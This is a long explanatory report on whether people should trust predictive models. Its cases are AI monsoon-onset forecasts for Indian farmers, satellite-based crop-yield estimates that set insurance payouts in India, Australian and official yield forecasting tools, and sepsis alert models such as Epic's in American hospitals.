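*How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the World Bank praised an AI forecasting system for helping small farmers in Telangana save as much as $560. This appears to refer to the trial by Burlig and colleagues. If so, the AI label is misleading, and Burlig and colleagues do not use it. Their forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, whose method dates from 2016 and uses climate data from the months before the monsoon to identify statistical "tipping points" that precede the rains in a particular region.

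The $560 figure is also much larger than their estimate for farmers as a whole. Forecast villages ended the season with $184 more in savings after debts, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.206). The $560 may apply to one group of farmers or come from an earlier analysis.

The trial is good evidence that farmers will act on an accurate forecast from people they have reason to trust. It gives no information about the accuracy of the AI models that the ministry used three years later.

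### Choosing the models for 2025

In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested six global AI models and the European Centre's physics-based model to find models for the ministry's programme. They measured how many days each forecast was from the true start of the rains, and how often the models missed the start or gave a false alarm. A false alarm can lead a farmer to plant just before a dry spell.

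The monsoon starts once a year in each place, so the main test period, 2019 to 2024, included only six starts per location. To test more starts, the researchers also ran the models on 1965 to 1978, years that predate the models' training data but have good rain-gauge records in India. In central India, most models' forecasts for the next 15 days were about two days more accurate than the historical average date. For 16 to 30 days ahead, most were about as accurate as the average date or worse.

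The team chose the European Centre's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes these as the models that best predicted the monsoon. Masiwal and colleagues, however, report that they had too few monsoon starts to rank the models definitively and that no model came first on every measure in every region. They also considered how practical each model was to run in real time.

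The models' raw probabilities were usually too high. NeuralGCM makes 30 forecasts at a time, so if 21 of them show the rains starting in a given week, its raw probability is 70%. Masiwal and colleagues compared such probabilities with past events and found that the rains had usually started less often than predicted. A farmer who trusted the raw probabilities would be too willing to plant.

### Counting what farmers already know

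A forecast can also reflect less information than the farmer who receives it already has. Historical records give the chance that the monsoon will start in any week of the year, and meteorologists often judge forecasts against these fixed averages, known as climatology. But by late June a farmer whose fields are still dry knows that the rains have not come early this year, which fixed climatology does not take into account.

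*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an area around 18°N, the latitude of northern Telangana. If the rains have not started by 26 June, fixed climatology gives a 9% chance that they will start in the next week. Accounting for the absence of rain so far raises the chance to 42%.

The two figures imply that the rains start after 26 June in about 21.4% of years. A farmer who is still waiting by then can rule out the other years, so the 9% becomes 9 / 21.4 = 42%. If this farmer trusted the 9% and put off preparing the land, the forecast would have done harm.

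Aitken and colleagues built a statistical model, called the evolving-expectations model, that makes this correction for every week and place using 124 years of rain-gauge data. It represents what a farmer could work out without a forecast. The AI models did not reliably beat it more than a week ahead, so the researchers decided not to send out the AI forecasts alone. If they had compared the AI models only with fixed climatology, they would have overestimated how much farmers could learn from the forecasts.

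To combine the two AI models with the statistical one, they first defined the start of the monsoon as a five-day rainy spell with at least as much rain as is typical locally and no ten-day dry spell in the following 30 days. They counted only rain after the monsoon had reached Kerala, because farmers in focus groups generally did not regard rain in April or May as part of the monsoon.

For each area, a regression fitted to past years then combined the statistical model's probability for each of the next four weeks with the wettest five days and driest ten days that each AI model predicted. The regression gave new probabilities that the monsoon would start in each of those weeks or later, and it corrected the overconfidence.

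The regression can weight each source differently depending on how far ahead the forecast is, giving more weight to AI predictions of rain for the coming week and more to historical patterns for the fourth week. It also gives less weight to a predicted rainy spell at a time of year when dry weather often follows. The AI models can't forecast rainfall well enough 60 days ahead to tell whether rain starting in a month will last, so that part of the forecast has to come from the historical record.

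In tests on 2000 to 2024, the blended forecast for the coming week had a Brier score, a measure of error in probabilities, about 25% better than fixed climatology's and about 15% better than the evolving-expectations model's. The second figure better reflects what the forecast added for a farmer who had noticed the dry fields. The advantage shrank for weeks further ahead but lasted through the fourth week, or the third in the test on 1965 to 1978.

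### The 2025 season

Both AI models, run on 20 May 2025, predicted heavy rain in the south followed by almost three dry weeks across much of central India. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. A farmer who heard that it had arrived early might have expected rain soon. The ministry kept sending weekly updates until the rains reached each area, according to *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* by PxD, a non-profit that helped design the messages.

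Aitken and colleagues report that the blended forecasts scored about 20% better than fixed climatology that season, partly because climatology did unusually badly. The blend was about as accurate as in a normal year, which is a good result for a season so unlike the average.

When scoring the forecasts, Aitken and colleagues excluded those sent after the rains had started, because they did not test the model's accuracy. The ministry sent messages to 28 areas, each roughly 200 kilometres across, and usually stopped only when the Meteorological Department had declared that the monsoon had reached at least half of the area. The Department defines the start of the monsoon differently from the researchers. By the researchers' definition, the rains had already started in seven areas before the first message went out, and in five others, one message went out one to three days after the start. A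 farmer who received a forecast of when the rains would start after they had already started could reasonably have trusted the next forecast less.

### Probabilities or instructions

Aitken and colleagues argue for giving farmers probabilities rather than having the ministry tell them when to plant, because farmers face different risks and know things about their own land and finances that the forecaster does not.

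Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first rains will be a false start. One farmer would gain 10,000 rupees by planting now if the rain continues, and would lose 20,000 if it stops. Planting is worthwhile for this farmer if the chance of a false start is below one in three. A neighbour would gain the same amount but has borrowed to buy seed, so a failed crop would do as much harm as losing 90,000 rupees. The neighbour should plant only if the chance is below one in ten. At 20%, the first farmer should plant and the neighbour should wait, so giving both the same instruction would be wrong for one of them.

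Aitken and colleagues prove a general version of this using Blackwell's theorem, a result from decision theory. If the probabilities are calibrated, every farmer does at least as well on average with them as with a yes-or-no message made from them, and some may do better. A farmer who wants a simple rule can make one from the probability, but a farmer told only "do not plant yet" can't recover the probability behind it.

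The proof assumes that farmers understand what the probabilities mean, but many in Zimbabwe did not. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that people's understanding varies with wording and context, and they used focus groups to help design the messages. PxD (2026) reports comparing several versions of the wording and format with farmers. Instructions may still be better for a farmer who does not know how a new seed variety copes with a dry spell, since an agricultural adviser may know more about that. A message could include both the probability and the advice.

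Some farmers will accept a forecast without combining it with what they already know. Correcting the forecast for overconfidence and accounting for the lack of rain so far protect these farmers most, because they would otherwise replace a good estimate of their own with a worse one.

Farmers in the Telangana trial got a range of dates and the number of past years in which the method had been right, rather than an instruction or a probability for that year's forecast. They responded sensibly, which suggests that such a count can convey uncertainty well enough to be useful, but the trial did not compare it with other wordings.

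### What farmers reported afterwards

After the 2025 forecasts, government call centres telephoned farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. Between 31% and 52% reported changing their planting decisions, according to Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025). Most changes involved preparing land or choosing when to sow, and some involved which crops or inputs to use.

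These figures can't show how many farmers changed their plans because of the forecast. Farmers adjust their plans every year as they watch the sky and talk to neighbours, and the long pause in 2025 gave them an obvious reason to. If 35% would have changed something anyway, a survey result of 40% would mean the forecast had influenced only about 5%. Farmers who remembered the messages may also have been more willing to answer, and some may have given a government caller the answer they thought the government wanted.

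Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are nonetheless a better test of a forecast than one season's harvest. A farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed because of a high risk of drought has made a sensible choice even if it rains and the yield is lower. Judging by the harvest would also be misleading in Telangana, where floods wiped out crops that farmers had good reason to plant. But the argument holds only if the forecast was calibrated, farmers understood it, and it caused the change. A farmer who misread the message and planted too early would also be counted as changing a decision.

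A randomised comparison from the same season could answer part of the question. The AEA RCT Registry's *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* reports that researchers sent recorded voice messages with the forecasts to farmers in 57 of 117 blocks (subdivisions of districts) and none to the other 60. In August 2025 they began telephone surveys about what farmers had planted and when. PxD's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025* places the experiment in the eastern state of Odisha and lists farmers' recall of the messages among its questions.

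However, farmers in all 117 blocks were due to receive the ministry's text messages, so the experiment has no group without a forecast. It can measure the effect of adding a voice message to a text. If the two groups planted alike, that could mean the texts were enough or that farmers ignored both kinds of message.

### The 2026 season

On 12 May 2026, the Meteorological Department launched its own AI system for forecasting the monsoon's local arrival, covering 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory (Informist, *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states*, 2026). The system was to give the probability of the monsoon arriving, up to four weeks ahead, every Wednesday. The Department planned to share the results with farmers through the agriculture ministry's digital systems (Mukherjee, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, 2026). Vajiram & Ravi's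 *Block-Level Monsoon Forecasting System* lists mobile apps, text messages and local agricultural advisers as the planned channels.

The new system defines the start of the rains much as the 2025 programme did. However, the Department describes the new system as a combination of AI and conventional weather models, whereas the 2025 programme blended two AI models with historical rainfall. Good results from 2025 are therefore only indirect evidence about the 2026 forecasts.

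Farmers could easily confuse the new forecasts with two others that the Department made that spring. One, issued on 15 May, predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, 2026). The monsoon arrived about nine days after that date, five days outside the forecast's four-day margin, according to the Deccan Chronicle editorial *Monsoon* (2026). The failure of the Kerala forecast is almost no evidence of how well the AI system predicted the rains in, say, Madhya Pradesh.

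The Department's seasonal forecast covered total rainfall. With El Niño developing, the Department first predicted 92% of the long-term average and later lowered this to 90%, a minister told Parliament, according to IANS's *IMD El Nino Forecast Aids Monsoon Preparedness* (2026). It also gave a 60% chance of deficient rainfall, Sangomla (2026) reported in *Monsoon 2026 has arrived*. When the AI system was launched, the Department said the new forecasts were not connected to the seasonal one. A farmer could use both, choosing a hardier crop based on the seasonal forecast and a sowing date based on the local one.

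On 11 June, officials expected below-average rain for two weeks because weather systems from the west had slowed the monsoon, according to Reuters' *India monsoon slows; below-average rain seen over next two weeks* (2026). June ended with 40% less rain than normal, and the monsoon picked up again only from 29 June, according to Sangomla's *Monsoon advances but July rainfall to be below normal* (2026). *Kharif 2026* (2026), a blog post from the agricultural technology company Cropin, reported that farmers had sown 20.8% less land in the first week of July than a year earlier, but that sowing recovered later that month. Dry soil was reason enough to wait, so the delay is not evidence that farmers followed a forecast.

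A season like this would have been a good test of the AI system, but the Department does not appear to have published a verification of its block-level forecasts or the number of farmers who received them. At the launch, the minister said the system's error margin was around four days. That figure means little unless we know how often the forecasts fall within it and how far ahead they are issued. In tests by Masiwal and colleagues, AI models were much less useful three or four weeks ahead than one week ahead, so a single margin is unlikely to hold at both ranges.

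A fair verification would compare each week's probabilities with the actual start of the rains in each block, separately for forecasts one, two, three and four weeks ahead. It would also need a baseline that accounts for whether the rains had already started, because when the monsoon is late, almost any forecast that reflects the dry weather so far will beat the historical average date. Aitken and colleagues planned to publish their own model's 2026 forecasts as they made them, which would let others check that model, though not the Department's.

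There is also no good evidence yet on whether farmers' trust changed in 2026. The Department's leaders may have raised expectations too far. Its director general suggested that on the day the monsoon reached Kerala, people would learn when it would arrive in states such as Uttar Pradesh and Punjab, and the minister spoke of "virtually charting out the itinerary of the monsoon". Both statements sound much more certain than a probability for each week, and they resemble the way officials in Ceará oversold their forecasts.

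A farmer who heard about the missed Kerala date might also have lost trust in the local forecasts, since both came from the same Department. The Telangana farmers judged a good forecast of the monsoon's start separately from the flood that followed, but an interviewer had visited them and explained what the forecast covered, which is much harder to do in a text message.

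## Crop-yield models in insurance, official estimates and farm decisions

The Indian farmers who received monsoon forecasts could ignore them, but farmers who insure their crops can't ignore the yield estimate that decides their payout. India's national crop insurance scheme, Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana, covered 24.1 million farmers by late August 2026, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (*Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana*, 2026). Since 2023, many states have used model estimates alongside or instead of sample harvests to work out what insurers owe. Grain growers in Australia and government analysts in Europe and the United States also use yield models, but they can disregard the results.

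### From satellite images to tonnes per hectare

A yield model starts from a map of where the crop is growing, which analysts draw from satellite images. It then tracks how green those fields are through the season. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so a standard measure of greenness is:

(near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A field that reflects 45% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light scores 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Bare soil scores much lower.

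A semi-physical model uses greenness to estimate how much sunlight a crop absorbed, then converts that into plant matter and then into grain. Suppose a wheat crop absorbs 400 megajoules of usable sunlight per square metre over the season and makes 2.5 grams of plant matter from each megajoule. That comes to 1,000 grams per square metre, or 10 tonnes per hectare. If grain makes up 40% of the weight, the yield is 4 tonnes per hectare. Both the total weight and the yield fall within the ranges for wheat in *GeoSpatial Technology for Crop yield Estimation (YES-TECH)* (2026) by HARSAC, the space agency of the northern state of Haryana. Heat or drought reduces the plant matter the crop makes from the same sunlight.

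A machine learning model does not need these steps. Its developers train it on satellite, weather and soil data from past seasons, together with the yields that officials recorded in each place, and it learns which patterns went with good and bad harvests. *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh* (Mahaur and Khurana, 2026) reports that the central Indian state uses machine learning for soybean and rice in the monsoon season and a semi-physical model for wheat in winter.

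Either type can miss damage that doesn't show in the leaves. If many of a soybean crop's pods are empty, the share of the plant's weight that is beans might fall from 40% to 20%. The yield would halve, but the field could look the same from above. In the monsoon season, cloud also hides the crop from ordinary satellite cameras.

A farmer can't easily check an insurance yield estimate against their own harvest, because the estimate is an average for a whole insurance unit, typically a village or a small group of villages. An analyst forecasting a region's yield gets an official figure to compare with the forecast only once a year, after the harvest. Even then, a model can match the regional figure while being far too high in one village and far too low in the next.

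### How much weight India gives the model

India's crop insurance payouts used to depend on sample harvests, known as crop-cutting experiments. Officials choose fields at random, mark out a small plot in each, harvest it and weigh the crop. They do this more than a million times a year. The experiments take a lot of time and labour, and people can tamper with the results.

The agriculture ministry introduced the Yield Estimation System based on Technology, or YES-TECH, in 2023, starting with rice and wheat. It blends the two estimates:

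yield used = weight × model estimate + (1 − weight) × sample-harvest estimate

The Ministry of Agriculture & Farmers Welfare's *Operational Guidelines 2023* (2023) gave the model a weight of at least 30% in the first year, to be raised gradually by 10 to 20% based on experience. States could choose a higher weight from the start. If the ministry meant at least ten percentage points a year, a state that began at 30% in 2023 should have reached 60% by 2026.

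Most states have moved more slowly. In August 2026 the Press Information Bureau put the weight at up to 50% in certain states. Mahaur and Khurana list five states at 30% and three at 40%, while Madhya Pradesh went straight to 100%. They put Haryana at 40%, but HARSAC gives the state's accepted weight as 30% and says it is willing to go to 100%. The Himachal Pradesh Department of Agriculture (2026) says the 2023 guidelines still applied in 2026–27. The national government expects sample harvests to disappear gradually as more states adopt the system (Prime Minister's Office, *Cabinet approves modification addition of the features provisions*).

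This weight is the same as the weight of advice in laboratory experiments, except that officials set it in advance for everyone. The formula used for a forecaster and a model gives 30% as the best weight when the model's typical error is about 1.5 times that of the sample harvests. A weight of 100% makes sense only if the sample harvests add nothing useful, for instance because too many of them are false.

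The guidelines base the model's weight on how a state records its sample harvests, not on either source's measured error. Where officials log more than 75% of a district's samples in the ministry's phone app, the weight stays at 30%. Where they log less than 10%, it rises to 50%. Relying less on samples that nobody can check is reasonable, but this rule could also give more weight to a model that is performing badly. The ministry can replace the sample harvests entirely with a model estimate if a state submits them late or an insurer disputes them.

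### One payout under two weights

The insurance pays for the shortfall below a threshold yield:

payout = (threshold yield − yield used) / threshold yield × sum insured

The threshold is the average yield of the best five of the past seven years, multiplied by a coverage level such as 90%. In an example from Mahaur and Khurana, the threshold for soybean is 999 kilograms per hectare and the sum insured is 42,000 rupees per hectare. Suppose the sample harvests give a yield of 750 kilograms per hectare and the model gives 900.

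With a weight of 30%, the yield used is 0.3 × 900 + 0.7 × 750 = 795 kilograms, and the payout is 204 / 999 × 42,000, or about 8,577 rupees per hectare. With a weight of 100%, the yield used is 900 kilograms, and the payout is 99 / 999 × 42,000, or about 4,162 rupees per hectare.

| Weight on the model | Yield used (kg per hectare) | Payout (rupees per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 750 | 10,468 |
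| 30% | 795 | 8,577 |
| 100% | 900 | 4,162 |

If the sample harvests are right, the model has overestimated the yield by 20%. Insurers' own remote-sensing teams told Mahaur and Khurana that errors of 20 to 30% were possible. If the model's estimate gets full weight, this error costs the farmer 60% of the payout, because the insurance covers only the gap below the threshold. If the model is right and somebody tampered with the samples, the old system would have paid two and a half times what it should have. The farmer can't tell from the payout which has happened.

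### What farmers in Madhya Pradesh objected to

Mahaur and Khurana spoke to about 50 farmers from 13 villages in Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha, three districts where farmers had reportedly demanded an end to YES-TECH payouts. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why farmers object than of how many do.

Between 2018 and 2024, payouts in these districts fell from 2.18 billion rupees to 552 million for the monsoon season, and from 1.1 billion to 93 million for the winter season, according to Down To Earth's *Beyond the lens* (2026). Better harvests may explain some of the decline. State officials told Mahaur and Khurana that losses had been smaller in recent years, but farmers said they had suffered substantial losses almost every year.

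Many large-scale soybean farmers thought the estimates were inaccurate, and some wanted the state to go back to sample harvests. They said satellite images could not show what was inside a pod. An agricultural officer confirmed several cases in Bhopal where the crop looked ready to harvest but the pods were empty. State officials attributed this to seed varieties and farming methods. Even if they are right, a model that counted those pods as full would overestimate the yield.

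Other complaints were about the insurance rather than the model. One farmer asked what a satellite would do about a herd of deer that had just ruined the crops. Under the ministry's guidelines, cover for damage by wild animals is an optional extra that farmers can buy only where their state offers it. Another farmer had received nothing for four years despite losing more than 60% of the soybean crop in at least two of them. That can happen even when the estimate is accurate, because payouts depend on the average yield for the whole insurance unit, and the neighbours may have had good harvests. Rural Voice's *Fasal Bima* reports that the head of one insurance company agrees this mismatch is inherent in the scheme's design. Farmers who judge the model by their own fields will therefore sometimes blame it for accurate estimates.

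Farmers also missed having someone to ask. Under the old system, the *patwari*, a local land-records official, visited the fields and could discuss a claim. District officials could not take over this role because they often knew little about how the model produced its estimates, and they said staff needed training.

Small farmers had less reason to miss the patwari. Several told Mahaur and Khurana that big farmers had used their ties with local officials and politicians to get large payouts. But farmers who distrusted the old system did not always trust the new one. One farmer in Vidisha had watched the patwari's relatives receive payouts year after year, and had received nothing under YES-TECH either.

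Some farmers who also grew wheat and rice were satisfied, mainly because the money now came on time. In Jabalpur district, rice growers received payouts after several years without any. These opinions largely match what each group gained or lost, so they are weak evidence of whether the yield estimates were accurate.

### Why payouts fell

Insurers blame the old sample harvests for today's low payouts. They say influential farmers got officials to record yields below the true ones, which increased payouts at the time but lowered the threshold for later years. Mahaur and Khurana give an example in which a history of low recorded yields lowers the threshold from 999 to 762 kilograms. A harvest of 750 kilograms then leads to a payout of about 680 rupees per hectare instead of 10,468. Insurers benefit from lower payouts, so their account alone would be weak evidence, but district officials and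 small farmers described the same manipulation.

State officials offered another explanation, which fits poorly with this one. They said the machine learning models had learned from the old sample harvests and reproduced their errors. Suppose every past yield was recorded 20% too low. The threshold would be 799 kilograms instead of 999, but a model trained on those records would also estimate a harvest of 750 kilograms as 600. The payout would be unchanged, because the shortfall would still be about 25% of the threshold (199 / 799 instead of 249 / 999). False records lower the payout only if the new estimates have less of the old bias. A different error, such as counting empty pods as full, would also lower it.

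Mahaur and Khurana conclude that false records are the main cause and that the technology has not failed. That is plausible, but their interviews can't establish it. Someone would have to compare the model's estimates with carefully supervised harvests in the same villages to distinguish false records from model error.

State officials also expect the models to improve as they learn from recent yield estimates that the technology produced. But training a model on its own past estimates can't reveal where they were wrong. Madhya Pradesh had about 131,000 points for checking crops on the ground in August 2025, but field agents record features such as crop height, foliage and soil moisture, which can show that a crop is unhealthy but not how much grain it produced. District officials added that agents sometimes made the checks mainly to meet targets.

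The ministry's guidelines describe a way to keep sample harvests but make tampering harder. Satellite data help choose the plots, and officials learn the locations only a few days before harvest. This would leave less time to pressure anyone, and the results could be used to test the model as well as to pay farmers.

### Disputes in Haryana

Cotton farmers in two districts of Haryana, Bhiwani and Charkhi Dadri, fought until 2026 for their payouts from the 2023 monsoon season. According to The Tribune, the farmers said that their claims came to 2.8 billion rupees based on sample harvests, and that a state technical committee's decision then cut the total to 800 million. Technology-based estimates had replaced the sample harvests.

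In May 2026 the state's grievance committee ruled for the farmers and told the insurer, Kshema General Insurance, to pay nearly 2.55 billion rupees based on the sample harvests, according to The Tribune's *After year-long battle, Bhiwani, Charkhi Dadri cotton farmers* (2026). The Tribune's *Major relief for farmers* (2026) reports that the committee said the switch had deprived many farmers of their "rightful insurance claim". The ruling is not evidence that the sample-harvest figures were more accurate.

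The ministry told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, that nobody had reported a dispute over YES-TECH for that season. It may have answered before it heard of the cotton dispute, or it may not have counted cotton, which was not one of the system's first two crops. Farmers in two districts were contesting a technology-based payout, and the ministry's answer would have given them little confidence in the system.

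Insurers object to yield figures too. In another Haryana case, the insurer Kshema challenged sample harvests from 231 insurance units for the winter of 2023–24. The Tribune reported that a central committee rejected its appeal, so farmers were due 855 million rupees. The ministry told the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025) that technology had greatly reduced disputes between states and insurers.

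Farmers may still be dissatisfied even if there are fewer disputes of that kind, because the formal procedure for contesting yields is between the state and the insurer, and farmers have to use separate grievance channels. A case can reach the central committee only if the two sides' estimates differ by more than 25%, among other conditions. In the soybean example, an overestimate of 25% would cut the payout by three quarters.

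### A model that growers could test

Australian grain growers have had much more control over a yield model called Yield Prophet, described in *Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers* (Hochman, van Rees and colleagues, 2009). This internet service simulates crop growth using equations for processes such as water uptake, rather than machine learning.

A grower enters the soil type, the water and nitrogen in the soil before sowing, the crop variety, the rain so far and any fertiliser. The model then simulates the rest of the season many times, each time with the weather from a different past year, and gives a range of likely yields. The grower can run it again with more nitrogen to see whether the extra grain would probably pay for the fertiliser.

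The simulation describes one field, so the grower can compare it with the harvest there. The service followed FARMSCAPE, a project in which researchers worked closely with farmers and tested simulations against the farmers' own crops. This approach won over many of the farmers, but it took too much of the researchers' time to offer widely.

Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that farmers had mostly avoided earlier computer tools of this kind. They argue that farm managers look for a good enough decision and then watch how it turns out, rather than calculating the best one. A simulation that growers can update during the season suits this approach better than a single recommendation.

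Growers can also have good reasons to stop using such a service. Soil tests cost money, and in a very dry year there may be no fertiliser decision left to make. *Farmers use intuition to reinvent analytic decision support* (McCown, Carberry and colleagues, 2012) argues that farmers used simulations to improve their own intuition. A grower who has learned over several seasons how much yield to expect from a given amount of stored water may no longer need to pay for the service. There is little evidence of how many growers left for each reason, so a fall in subscriptions would not necessarily mean a fall in trust.

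### Official forecasters

Analysts at the European Union's Joint Research Centre forecast national crop yields throughout the season. They look at crop simulations, weather, satellite data and past trends, then decide on a figure. The US Department of Agriculture surveys farmers and measures plants in sample fields. A board of its statisticians sets the official forecast and can consider satellite-based estimates among other sources.

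Paudel, de Wit and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability of deep learning models for crop yield forecasting*, trained neural networks on the Joint Research Centre's data. One type of network was more accurate than a simpler machine learning model for soft wheat in Germany, and about as accurate for the other crops and countries they tested. They then calculated how much each input influenced the forecasts and asked agronomists and yield modellers to examine the results. The network captured the effects of long-term trends, soil and plant growth well, but captured those of extreme heat and moisture poorly.

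An analyst could therefore give the network less weight during a heatwave or drought, when governments and grain traders most need a good forecast. But the experts in the study judged explanations, and nobody measured whether those explanations would have changed a published forecast.

Most research on machine learning yield forecasts measures only accuracy. There is little evidence of how far analysts at either institution move their official figures towards such a forecast. The analysts could collect this evidence with little effort by writing down their own estimate before looking at the model's.

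### When people cannot opt out

An insured farmer in Madhya Pradesh who distrusts the model can escape it only by giving up the insurance, whereas a grower can simply stop using Yield Prophet and an official forecaster can give a model less weight next month. Giving up the insurance means losing a subsidy that covers much of the premium. Farmers pay at most 2% of the sum insured for food grains and oilseeds in the monsoon season. Banks deduct the premium automatically from farmers with crop loans, unless they file an opt-out form at least seven days before enrolment closes.

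Enrolment is therefore a poor measure of trust in the model. The Press Information Bureau presents voluntary enrolment as a sign that farmers trust the scheme. But in Madhya Pradesh, the number of insured farmers rose by 12% to 2.68 million in the 2025 monsoon season, although farmers in several districts had protested about low payouts in 2024–25. They may have distrusted the estimates and still thought cheap insurance was worth having. Some uninsured farmers told Mahaur and Khurana that they did not plan to join because they were unsure how claims would be settled.

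Farmers in this position can't show their distrust by using the model less, so they protest and appeal instead. They also have little to base trust on. Many soybean farmers did not know how the model worked or whom to ask, and they had no record of how accurate it had been in their own village. The Australian growers could build such a record themselves over successive harvests.

The government decides how far to rely on the model, so it needs evidence of when the model is wrong. States that blend the two estimates can already make a first check, because they have a model estimate and a sample harvest for the same place. They could publish both figures for every insurance unit. Farmers could then see whether a low payout came from the model, the samples or the threshold, and would know what to challenge. A state that gives the model full weight and stops weighing crops could not publish this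 comparison.

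## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Nurses and doctors in American hospitals can disregard a model's output, unlike insured farmers in India. They may receive several sepsis alerts in a shift, and each time they either go back to the patient or dismiss the alert.

Clinicians have received three sepsis alert systems very differently. The Epic Sepsis Model comes with the most common hospital records software in the United States, and doctors have complained about its false alarms. At five hospitals that used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, clinicians responded to nearly nine in ten alerts. At Duke University Hospital, the nurses who ran a system called Sepsis Watch and telephoned emergency doctors about it thought more highly of it than the doctors did.

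### From a patient's record to an alert

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a 2026 evaluation, cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. If that is a relative increase, an hour's delay would raise a patient's risk of dying from 10% to 10.4%. The change is small for one patient, but American hospitals treat about 1.7 million adults with sepsis a year.

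Sepsis is hard to recognise because its symptoms, such as a fast heart rate and shortness of breath, can also come from lung disease, a blood clot or walking down a corridor. Treating everyone who might have it would expose many people to antibiotics they do not need.

An alert starts with the measurements that staff enter in a patient's electronic record. Software turns them into a risk score, which Epic's model recalculates every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software sends a warning, which may go to the doctor, the bedside nurse or a nurse elsewhere in the building. *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* (2024), a study of English hospitals, reports that some warnings block the screen until a senior colleague overrides them, some prompt staff for a reply, and others only put a mark beside a name on a list.

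Acting on a sepsis alert normally means reassessing the patient. Giving antibiotics to every flagged patient would be overreliance, and so would assuming that a patient without an alert is safe.

### Epic's model at Michigan

Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018. Three years later, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the model's first independent test. They reviewed 38,455 stays at the university's hospital and found sepsis in 2,552 of them, or about 7%.

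The Michigan team measured discrimination, which is how well the scores separate patients who develop sepsis from those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Epic's documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63.

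At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 83% of those who didn't (its specificity). Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 12% of the model's alerts were right (its positive predictive value). The model flagged 18% of all patients.

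Applying these rates to 1,000 patients shows why most alerts were false.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts are right, or about 13%. The study's figure is slightly lower because the exact sepsis rate was 6.6%. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 13 to 1, so wrongly flagging 17% of the patients without sepsis produces far more false alerts than there are cases to catch. Even if the model had caught all 70 cases, 158 of its 228 alerts would have been false. In a group where 20% of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 33%.

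About 12% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. A nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right about 88% of the time, but that does not justify dismissing them all, because missing sepsis is much worse than checking a patient unnecessarily.

But doctors had already begun treating many of those cases. Only 183 of the patients flagged by the model had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly. They made up 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases, not 7% of the cases that clinicians missed, as MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) describes them. The model flagged 6,971 patients, or 38 for each of the 183. If each check took ten minutes, staff would spend more than six hours finding one patient whose treatment was late.

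Repeated alerts add to clinicians' work. Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, told an interviewer about a patient with a lung disease that caused breathlessness and a rapid heart rate. The software flagged the patient for possible sepsis two or three times a day. Habib thought this distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient. Clinicians use the term "alert fatigue" for the tendency of people who get too many alerts to respond to them less, including the ones that matter.

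Epic objected that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to flag many possible cases. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also miss more cases, and the model was already missing two thirds of them. Michigan's threshold was also within the range Epic suggested. The choice of threshold does not explain the low AUC either, because AUC summarises performance across all thresholds.

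### Alerts that follow the doctor

Epic's figures differed from Michigan's largely because the two defined sepsis and its onset differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and that it had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when.

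A model trained this way can score well by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried. A later Michigan study tested for this by using only data from before patients had any relevant tests or treatment, and the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports scores of 87% with all the data and 53% with only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

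An alert that arrives an hour after the doctor has ordered a blood culture may be correct, but the doctor learns nothing from it. Verification can easily overlook this fault because a late alert, unlike a false alarm, counts in the model's favour if it is correct.

### Why hospitals adopted it without testing it

By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model. It was free and already part of their records software. Federal agencies judge hospitals partly on how they handle sepsis, so managers had a reason to install a sepsis alert. The US Food and Drug Administration had not reviewed many such models, which left hospitals to check them themselves.

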